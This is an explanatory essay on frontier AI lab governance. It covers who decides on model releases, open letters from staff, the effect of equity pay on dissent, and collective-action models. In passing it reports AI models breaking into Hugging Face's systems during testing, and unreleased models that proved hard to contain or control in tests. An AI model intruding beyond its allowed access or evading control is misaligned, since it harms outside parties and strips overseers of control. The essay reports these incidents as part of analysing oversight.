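# Can AI company employees resist commercial pressure on catastrophic risk, and what protects safety teams?

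## Who decides about safety in a frontier AI company

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the United States and Britain are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Some of them warn the public about their own products. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares on the stock market included warnings about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). Whether the people inside such a company can put safety first when it costs money depends a good deal on who holds which powers. Most of those powers affect the recurring decision of whether to release a new model.

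### How catastrophic risk differs from ordinary product risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, from mass deaths to human extinction. Companies set different thresholds for it, and OpenAI's own documents use two. OpenAI's main safety framework (a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides) is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It counts harm as "severe" if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

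A defective product mostly hurts the people who bought it. If a car has bad brakes, its drivers sue and other buyers go elsewhere, so the maker pays for the defect and fixes it. A model that helps somebody build a biological weapon would mostly kill people who never bought anything from the company. Take a hypothetical company worth $100 billion, with a release that will earn $3 billion but has a 2% chance of causing $500 billion of damage to the public. The public's expected loss is 0.02 × 500, or $10 billion. The owners cannot lose more than the company itself, so their expected loss is 0.02 × 100, or $2 billion, and on average they gain $1 billion from the release.

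A more valuable company has more to lose, which narrows the gap. OpenAI was worth roughly $500 billion in late 2025, so courts could in principle make it pay for harm at the bottom of its own "severe" range. But OpenAI also plans for models that might help cause millions of deaths, and no company could pay for that. (Its staff would share in the worst outcomes like everybody else. Still, each of them holds a far larger share of the gains than of the losses.)

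Such a harm may also happen only once. One of OpenAI's criteria for the dangers it tracks most closely is that the harm would be immediate or that nobody could feasibly remedy it. A company cannot learn to prevent such disasters by letting them happen and investigating them, so the case for delaying a release rests on test results and forecasts, which informed colleagues can interpret differently.

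Sales of a model begin on the day of release, but any harm may follow much later or not at all. That timing strengthens commercial pressure, meaning the pull of revenue, investors, rivals and staff wealth towards faster or riskier decisions. Anthropic will probably spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

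### The path of a release decision

OpenAI set out its own process for safety decisions in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so some details may have changed.

The path starts with the safety team, whose job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the company's own models. Before release, the team runs automated tests on every new frontier model in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. It checks, for example, whether the model gives a person with only basic technical training real help in making a known biological or chemical threat. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over who does this work at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team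 remains. In November 2026 OpenAI also began a pilot, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that brings four outside organisations on site to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, receives the test results in a Capabilities Report and judges whether the model has crossed one of two thresholds. "High" means that the model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI then needs adequate safeguards before releasing it. "Critical" means that the model opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well. The panel also reads a Safeguards Report, which covers how harm could still occur, the evidence that each protection works, and the remaining risk. The panel can recommend release, ask for more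 evidence, or recommend extra safeguards or conditions. OpenAI wants such recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The panel only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The chief executive also appoints the panel's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can make decisions without the panel, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster".

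The full board ranks above the chief executive and may reverse the chief executive's decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety decisions, can halt releases, and may review any decision and call for reports. Version 2 does not require a director to sign before a release goes ahead, so the chief executive's decision stands unless the directors act. The chief executive and the board therefore hold stopping power, the authority to halt or delay a training run or release, while the people who run the tests have none.

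OpenAI can also change the rules. Version 2 of its framework mainly told the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. On 1 September 2026 it announced, in *Path to Astra*, that a model called Astra had become its first to reach Critical, for cybersecurity, and that stronger safeguards would accompany the release. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the rewriting had begun as Astra neared that threshold, and the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. (In that breach, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.) It is reasonable to revise rules that predate the model, but under version 2 a change to the framework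 is decided the same way as a release. The advisory panel makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides, so the person under the most pressure to ship can also approve new conditions for shipping unless the board steps in.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's written policies also take competitors into account. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it says so publicly, judges that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls voluntary, covers cases where Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the risk others have already created. Such decisions need approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic's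 RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic can also declare the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and still proceed. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, according to Anthropic's list of changes.

### Who appoints the people at the top

Directors hire and fire the chief executive. The law requires them to inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and to act for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves (the duty of loyalty). *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that in a typical startup, the venture capital firms that fund the company often hold most of the votes and sit on the board. Those firms can then influence who runs the company and what it spends.

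A company that wants its directors to weigh safety against profit can change their legal duties or who chooses the directors. Those duties depend partly on the charter, the founding document that a company files with the state and that binds its board. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit along with shareholders' returns. Anthropic's charter commits the company to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped the company design its structure.

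A nonprofit with no shareholders appoints the board of OpenAI's business. Anthropic's trust has a similar but narrower right. The nonprofit and the trust are both mission guardians. A mission guardian is a person or body that has legal power over a company, has a duty to its mission, and can overrule its investors.

At the end of 2026 the five companies compare as follows.

- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can replace every director of OpenAI's for-profit company, and at the October 2025 restructuring it held 26% of the shares, against about 27% for Microsoft and 47% for staff, former staff and other investors, as the company sets out in OpenAI's *Our structure*.
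- Anthropic's trust elects a majority of its board, and under the terms of the stock market listing a single share belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, Lichtenberg reports.
- Alphabet, a listed company, owns Google DeepMind through Google, and Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of Alphabet's votes.
- Meta, also listed, develops its models in-house, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls more than half of the votes with less than 15% of the shares.
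- SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026 and listed in June; before the listing Musk held about 42% of SpaceX and 79% of its votes, by the figures of Electrek.

If an employee at Meta or SpaceX appeals to the board against the chief executive, the chief executive can vote out the directors. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have put a body above management to protect the company's mission, and most of the useful evidence on whether such bodies work comes from those two companies.

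Their guardians have different financial interests, though. The trust's share in Anthropic carries no economic rights. The OpenAI Foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A cautious decision that lowers OpenAI's value therefore also reduces what the Foundation has to give away. OpenAI regards this link as a strength because it ties the Foundation's resources to the company's growth.

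Employees also have a financial interest. Much of a frontier lab employee's pay is equity, meaning company shares or rights to shares. Staff at a private company cannot sell their shares on an exchange, so many wait for a tender offer, an arranged sale of shares for cash. xAI staff had a similar chance during the SpaceX merger, when they could swap their shares for SpaceX stock or sell them back to the company, according to The Decoder's *Musk merges money losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO*. A stock market listing makes selling easier, but it also lets everyone see how each delay affects the share price. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 without settling on a date, as Wehner reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026).

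### Three questions and four views

Arguments about safety inside these companies often run together three questions that can have different answers.

Whether employees object depends on what they know, what they believe, and what they risk by speaking up. Dissatisfied members of an organisation can leave, or they can stay and object, responses the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. OpenAI's written rules make some room for voice. Any employee may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory panel's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information, and may report a suspected breach of the framework.

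Whether an objection can stop a release depends on the powers set out in writing. A researcher at OpenAI can see a summary, disagree with it and report a concern, and the release can still go ahead the next morning. An open letter with hundreds of signatures is good evidence that employees will object, but it doesn't show that anyone has to act on their objections.

A board can hold a power for years because nobody has had a reason to fight it, so its power to stop a company may not survive a high-stakes test. OpenAI's directors used their right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Investors and staff pushed back, and nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back as chief executive, under a new board that kept only one of the old directors, as Fan and Nguyen recount. The directors had complained of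 Altman's lack of candour, not of a dangerous release, so this was not a clean test of a safety veto. But it shows that a legally valid power can fail within a week. In this case, employees objected in large numbers, and effectively, against the body whose job was to guard the mission. The commercial stakes have grown since. By November 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, while its results for the quarter were nearly 20% below its own projections, EconoTimes reports.

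People who have thought about these questions tend towards one of four views. Some believe employees can resist commercial pressure, because a lab cannot build its models without a fairly small number of people who are hard to replace and who take the danger seriously. Others expect pay, hiring and competition to weaken that resistance over time, even among people who joined because of safety. The designers of Anthropic's trust and of OpenAI's nonprofit control rely instead on the board and on guardians with a legal duty to the mission. Still others think only outside enforcement will work, since a company can rewrite its own rules but not exempt itself from the law. Some proposals combine these views. Fan and Nguyen, for example, want legislators to amend corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board.

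## The case that employees can hold their companies back

The argument that employees can resist commercial pressure has four premises: skilled staff are scarce, many joined because of the mission, they learn of dangers before outsiders do, and they can act together. If all four are true, a chief executive who wants to ship a dangerous model needs help from people who can refuse.

### What gives staff their leverage

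In early 2025, a venture capitalist who had invested in AI for more than a decade argued in Brookings' *Researchers United* that employees can hold their companies back, and urged readers to pay less attention to chief executives and more to researchers. One accomplished technologist had guessed that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and standout researchers earned $5 million a year or more. A lab that lost several of them could not replace them quickly, because the doctorates behind such work take years.

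The labs have grown a great deal since. OpenAI had about 700 employees in late 2023. By July 2026, LinkedIn listed 10,473 people at OpenAI and 5,567 at Anthropic, according to figures reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The argument relies on researchers who are hard to replace. They can be only a small part of these workforces, so a lot depends on whether they would act. Automation may also weaken employees' position. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That may make the people who direct the models more valuable for now, but staff cannot withhold work that a model can do without them.

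The Brookings author expected staff to care more about risk than their bosses do, since staff hear more criticism and have less pride at stake in changing their minds. Some staff do care, including two team leaders still working at Anthropic who publicly backed a departing colleague's warning in September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The other, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

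But people who believe in the danger do not always slow down. The colleague who left, Jacob Coxon, said Anthropic's staff understood the risks well and raced anyway because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. A person who joined for the mission can sincerely believe this and see it as a reason to build faster.

Staff usually learn of dangers first, because they test models that nobody outside the company has seen. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was an exception. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

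Scarcity gives researchers influence because, as Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), managers listen more closely to people who could plausibly leave. But he also argued that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about an organisation's decline tend to go first, depriving it of its best critics. A researcher with several rival offers can credibly threaten to leave, but has little reason to stay for a long internal fight.

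### How a letter gathers signatures, or fails to

A hundred people can share a worry and still do nothing about it, because each is waiting for the others. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained this with a model of choices whose downside depends on how many others make the same choice. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

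Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 in a square where a riot might start. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. Granovetter then replaced the person with threshold 1 with somebody with threshold 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins, because everyone else has a threshold of at least 2.

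Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share that has joined by step t. Everyone whose threshold is at or below r(t) will have joined by the next step, so r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops when F(r) = r. The average threshold alone doesn't determine where that happens. Granovetter tried a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25. When the standard deviation was below about 12.2, no more than about six people in 100 acted. When it was just above 12.2, nearly all of them did.

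Suppose 100 researchers at a lab privately want to delay a release, and one of them circulates a letter. The first to sign risks being seen as a troublemaker, while the eightieth risks very little. If nobody is willing to sign second, the letter fails with one signature, and management may conclude that the other 99 are content. Granovetter warned against inferring people's views from a total in this way. Long lists can mislead too, since the nine-hundredth signer may have only mild views and face little risk among so many others.

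Friendships can affect whether someone joins a collective action, and colleagues in a lab know one another. A person who will join once half of a crowd of 100 has joined will stay out when only 48 have. But if 20 of the crowd are friends, 15 of those friends have joined, and each friend counts double, the person perceives 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins.

Organisers can lower people's thresholds for signing by accepting anonymous signatures, putting famous names at the top, or collecting names at several companies at once. Real letters are probably also less fragile than the crowd in the square. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes such cascades less sensitive to small changes in the group. Someone who signs on impulse can fill a gap that would otherwise stop everyone else.

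### Project Maven and the Pentagon letters

A long list of signatures is weak evidence that employees can hold a company back if the signers risked nothing and the company lost nothing by agreeing. Most of the protests that asked companies to turn down money were about military contracts, so they apply to catastrophic risk only by analogy.

The best-known success came at Google. In 2018 roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* recounts. The signers took some risk by opposing work their management had accepted, and Google gave up the contract.

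That victory lasted eight years at most. In April 2026 Google announced a deal that lets the Pentagon use its models in classified work for any lawful government purpose.

Staff had tried to prevent this. In late February the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow wider military use, and Anthropic was refusing. Employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to keep refusing permission for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported. Its drafters understood Granovetter's problem. They accused the Pentagon of playing on each company's fear that the other would give in, and they expected this tactic to fail once staff at both companies knew one another's position, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI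 employees sign open letter urging limits* reported.

The Decoder counted nearly 50 signers at OpenAI and 175 at Google when the letter began, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 in total by 10 March. The organisers told Diop that roughly half of the first 450 or so signers had withheld their names (*Google and OpenAI Employees Sign Letter Backing Anthropic in Pentagon Standoff*), so many evidently thought signing was risky.

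OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya reported, citing The Atlantic. More than 600 Google employees signed another letter asking the company to reject all classified work, according to Fortune (2026), but Google went ahead with it.

Neither company gave up the revenue. The signers may still have influenced the wording of Google's contract, which rules out both domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons when they lack appropriate human oversight. But Alex Turner, then a DeepMind research scientist, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that Google cannot veto particular uses. Anthropic did lose Pentagon business, but its chief executive himself had set the limits there.

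Turner had also tried to use the leverage of one person who would be very hard to replace, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), which Turner wrote as turntrout, describes a petition in which more than 250 DeepMind employees asked Dean to fight the deal. Turner thought Dean was important enough to stop it, or to force ethical limits into it, by threatening to leave. Dean signed a court brief backing Anthropic, but Google still made its deal. Turner left, and Dean left later, though Turner acknowledges that no public information links Dean's departure to the Pentagon. The episode would be a fair test of one scientist's leverage only if Dean actually threatened to leave.

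Protest at DeepMind continued after the deal, with greater personal consequences for those involved. Some staff turned to the Communication Workers Union and demanded an end to all use of Google's AI by the US Defense Department and the Israeli military. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, stopped work the day after the announcement by combining sick leave with holiday. She resigned in October and told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation, and that in principle she could never criticise Google in her lifetime. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report, includes both her statement and Google's reply that it had safe channels for concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

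### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest of the 2026 letters, "Pacing the Frontier", was about catastrophic risk and asked much less of the companies. It appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324.

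*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. Its signers wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask any company to slow down now.

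Most signers seem to have risked little. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. In a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), 267 of the 1,134 signers (24%) are anonymous, compared with roughly half in the early count of the Pentagon letter. People seem to have felt safer signing this letter, though about a quarter still chose to stay anonymous.

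Support varied a good deal between companies. The LinkedIn figures show that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of the launch, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. At Meta, 62 people signed on a day when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The blogger thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. Support was highest where the chief executive had signed, as the threshold model predicts, but Anthropic may also just hire more people who worry.

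The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky replied to the executives on the list: "It is their company. They could just stop." Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, complained that the text played down the danger. thezvi defended the vagueness as deliberate, because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the risk was or whether it was time to slow down. That is reasonable if the aim is a long list, but it means readers cannot tell from the list how many signers would back a real delay.

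Nolan reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic, partly in response to the letter, had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents like the Hugging Face breach. Altman, however, said the breach itself had forced OpenAI's pause. Either way, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, one month after the letter.

The letter may matter more for what staff learned about one another. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Employees at four rival companies now know that hundreds of their counterparts share the worry, which could make it easier for them to make a bigger demand later. But Hirschman's problem has already appeared. Coxon, Liguori and the DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch all signed in July and had resigned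 by late October, for differing reasons, so they can no longer join such a demand from inside.

### Doubts about the strongest unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Researchers and employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

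This strongly supports the idea that staff know first, since nobody outside could have tested those models, but it is weaker evidence that they will act. Mills's sources did not give their names or make a joint demand, and "many" could mean 50 people or 5,000. In Granovetter's terms, they seem to have high thresholds, meaning that each would act only after many others had. The article may lower those thresholds a little, because doubters who read it learn that others have doubts too.

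The only sign of a commercial sacrifice is in the companies' answers. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and cited delays early in a recent model's training that had allowed more work on security. Those delays presumably cost money, but Anthropic did not attribute them to pressure from staff.

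Employees are also debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. The companies would lose some sales, but fewer than it seems, because they could still sell products built with those models. Some of the danger would also remain. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### Single contracts and the core business

A sceptic could doubt that the Maven protest shows employees could stop a dangerous release. Google makes most of its money from advertising, so it could drop one drone contract with little effect on its business. A frontier lab that holds back its best model loses sales of its main product while its rivals keep selling theirs.

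The record since 2018 mostly supports the sceptic's view, and is worse than the sceptic supposes in one respect, because in 2026 protest failed against single contracts too. Competition probably explains part of that failure. OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and Nvidia all accepted Pentagon terms similar to Google's, so a refusal by Google would have denied the military very little. Refusing could also put far more than one contract at risk. The Pentagon had already ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products after Anthropic refused.

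Employees have changed a core business decision at an AI lab once, in 2023, when OpenAI's staff threatened to quit en masse and got Sam Altman reinstated. The episode shows that they had leverage, but it is poor evidence that they would use it to delay a product.

The Brookings author would answer that the place to look for staff influence is their daily work, not open letters. Staff shape the core business through what they choose to test, which problems they treat as urgent and whom they hire. Building a model takes many people, so a small committed group can change how it turns out. This is plausible but hard to check from outside, because a danger that somebody quietly fixed leaves no public trace. The author also conceded that perhaps no single employee could stop a release, that executives control the budgets, and that others will replace those who quit. The author proposed giving staff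 formal power, with either a representative on the board or works councils, the elected bodies through which employees in some countries advise management. The union campaign at DeepMind is a step in that direction, though its demands concern military use.

Competition between labs is the harder part of the objection. If one lab's staff won a delay, it might only send the lab's customers to a competitor. Employees could in principle avoid this problem more easily than their bosses, by making the same demand at every lab on the same day. Their bosses have a harder time because companies that agree to slow down may face problems under competition law, as Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out when he signed "Pacing the Frontier". A thousand employees of rival companies have now signed a single text, which asked the government for help. None of these letters asked a lab to hold back a particular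 model that its chief executive wanted to sell, so nobody knows how many of the thousand would sign such a letter, or how the lab would respond if they did.

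## The case that pay, hiring and competition wear resistance down

An Anthropic researcher who signed such a letter today would be opposing a decision that affects her own wealth and that of nearly everyone she works with. People who expect resistance to weaken point to shares that gain value when the company moves fast, the kind of people labs hire and promote, the way self-interest biases judgement, and the belief that a less careful rival would build the dangerous model anyway. Their argument doesn't depend on her being greedy or indifferent.

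### What staff own, and what a delay does to it

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its 5,300 employees then held about $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million each, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). At least 400 early hires held $100 million or more. The average overstates what a typical employee has. The seven co-founders' stakes come to about $139 billion, and if the $232 billion includes them, everyone else averages about $17.5 million.

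OpenAI is still private, but its staff have turned a good deal of their equity into cash. Fortune (2026) reported that its stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of about $11 million each, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported that by June 2026 OpenAI had completed at least eight sales in five years, worth more than $9 billion to its employees. In August 2026 OpenAI bought back about $7 billion more, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026).

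Anthropic ran fewer staff share sales before its listing. It held a buyback in May 2025 and another sale early in 2026. In the second, staff sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion in shares that investors had reportedly offered to buy. Some may have expected a better price after the listing.

Delaying a model makes every employee who holds these shares immediately poorer. Investors value a share by what they expect the company to earn, and a delay postpones revenue and gives customers time to try a competitor, so the share price falls. If the delay prevents a disaster, nobody sees what was prevented, so the share price doesn't reflect the benefit.

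Anthropic's autumn results give a rough idea of how much money is at stake. Revenue grew by 45% in three months, which disappointed investors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, attributed the slowdown partly to a period when the quality of Anthropic's models slipped relative to its rivals' (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Prediction markets' estimate of the company's value fell by about 4%, which would take about $1.8 million off a $44 million holding. A safety delay that let OpenAI pull ahead could plausibly cost as much.

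The timing of stock sales makes this worse. Anthropic's staff, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. So anyone who proposes a costly delay this winter is asking colleagues to accept it while most of their wealth is still in the shares.

Leaving can cost money too. In OpenAI's 2024 stock sale, current employees could each sell up to $10 million, while former employees were guaranteed only $2 million if too many people wanted to sell, according to Fortune (2024). Somebody who had resigned over safety might have had to wait to sell the other $8 million. Another employee stock sale was pending in November 2023, when OpenAI's staff threatened to quit.

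Equity can't fully explain haste, though. Sam Altman makes the final decision on OpenAI's releases, and Fortune reported in February 2026 that he had no equity and a salary of $76,000. Chief executives and researchers can want to win for reasons unrelated to shares.

### One employee's sums

A hypothetical researcher thinks her lab should delay a release. If she objects, she has a 30% chance of losing $5 million in future pay and shares, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the decision. Changing it would cut the risk of everyone's death by 1 percentage point. She values her own life at $10 million.

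Objecting costs her an expected $1.5 million (0.30 × $5 million). It lowers the risk of everyone's death by 1 in 100,000 (1/1,000 × 1/100). That reduction is worth $100 to her personally ($10 million ÷ 100,000), but it averts an expected 80,000 deaths among 8 billion people.

A purely selfish researcher would keep quiet, since speaking up would cost her 15,000 times what she would gain. She would do so even if she were certain to change the decision, because cutting her own risk of death by 1 percentage point is worth only $100,000 to her. Economists call this a public goods problem because she bears the cost of the safety herself, while nearly all the benefit goes to other people.

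But by the same sums, silence is hard to defend for anyone who cares even slightly about strangers. She would be paying $1.5 million to avert 80,000 deaths, or less than $19 per life, and very few people would refuse that trade if they believed the numbers. So if staff stay silent, many of them must doubt the numbers. They can do so honestly, because nobody knows the chance that one objection will change a release. If she puts that chance at 1 in a million, each life costs $18,750. If she thinks a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month, the benefit may shrink to almost nothing.

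The argument that commercial pressure wears resistance down depends heavily on what employees believe. Money gives them a reason to stay quiet, but a decent person also needs some reason to think that speaking up would achieve nothing.

### Stock options and silence

The best-known evidence that equity discourages ordinary employees from speaking up comes from research on accounting fraud. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines stock options, which let employees buy shares later at a fixed price and so pay off only if the share price rises. Overstating profits pushes up a company's share price, so employees with options gain as long as nobody reports the deception.

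The researchers studied 784 shareholder lawsuits alleging false accounts at 663 American companies between 1996 and 2011. Their control group was every company in a large executive-pay database that faced no such allegation, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School* (2016). They compared the stock options granted to staff below executive level before, during and after the alleged fraud. They also compared the accused companies where an employee blew the whistle with those where nobody did.

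Posner (2016) gives the main results, all as a percentage of the company's shares.

| Options for ordinary staff | Share of company |
|---|---|
| Granted before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Granted during it | 2.49% |
| Granted after its exposure | 1.67% |
| Granted by control companies | 1.62% |
| Granted during misreporting, no whistleblower | 2.44% |
| Granted during misreporting, with a whistleblower | 1.37% |

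Companies without a whistleblower granted 78% more options than companies with one. Their employees' accumulated options equaled 6.14% of company shares, compared with 3.47% at companies with a whistleblower.

These large differences don't prove that options kept employees silent. The researchers could not observe why employees did or did not report, and they called their evidence "circumstantial". In a reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan agreed and found the evidence puzzling in several respects. Alternatively, companies short of cash may both manipulate their accounts and pay people in options, or companies with overpriced shares may find options a cheap way to pay.

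Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that when ordinary staff receive more options, companies do more to massage their reported earnings, mostly by changing real business decisions rather than the bookkeeping. The link was weaker in companies under closer monitoring, and neither of the two alternative explanations, a shortage of cash or overpriced shares, accounted for it. This strengthens the idea that staff equity affects conduct, though it doesn't directly rule out those explanations for the finding about whistleblowers.

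*How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out an opposite argument about executives. A long-term shareholder should want somebody to stop a fraud before it ruins the company, so owning stock ought to encourage reporting. The same could hold at AI companies for accidents that would lead to lawsuits and lost customers. The argument applies much less to extinction, because no shareholders would survive to bear the financial loss.

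The fraud cases also differ from a frontier lab in other ways. An employee who reports fraud can point to a broken law and go to a regulator, while a researcher who thinks a lawful release is too risky has only a forecast, which her colleagues may dispute. But she probably has far more money at stake than the typical office worker in the fraud cases. On balance, the study is evidence that equity keeps some lab employees quiet, but it doesn't show how many.

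### Who joins and who rises

Resistance can also shrink without anybody changing their mind. People who think nobody should be building superhuman AI are unlikely to apply to a lab, and employees who come to think so are more likely than their colleagues to leave. Managers deciding on promotions can easily see who shipped a product, but not who prevented a problem.

Small differences of this kind add up. In a hypothetical lab of 1,000 people, 200 would support a costly delay. Each year 20% of those supporters leave, compared with 10% of everyone else, and the lab fills the vacancies with recruits, 10% of whom would support a delay. After five years the supporters number about 104, and the total keeps falling towards 53. The first to leave may also be those with the lowest thresholds in Granovetter's sense, so the lab would lose the people most likely to start a protest.

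Growth speeds this up. Most of OpenAI's present staff chose to join after the crisis of November 2023, knowing how it ended.

There is little evidence that labs favor people who believe in moving fast when they make promotions, and some evidence against it. If promotion filtered out worried people, concern at Anthropic should fall with seniority, but Samuel Marks reported that it rises. Fore also reports that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who care about the work more than the money. Such employees should be harder to sway with pay, but their devotion to the company's mission may also make them especially sure that the company has to win.

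Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, saw that certainty at Anthropic but wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", as Nolan reported. That is one former employee's impression. More than 1,300 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", most of them by name, so a better test would be to check in a few years whether the labs promoted the named signers as often as similar colleagues who didn't sign.

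### How self-interest affects judgement

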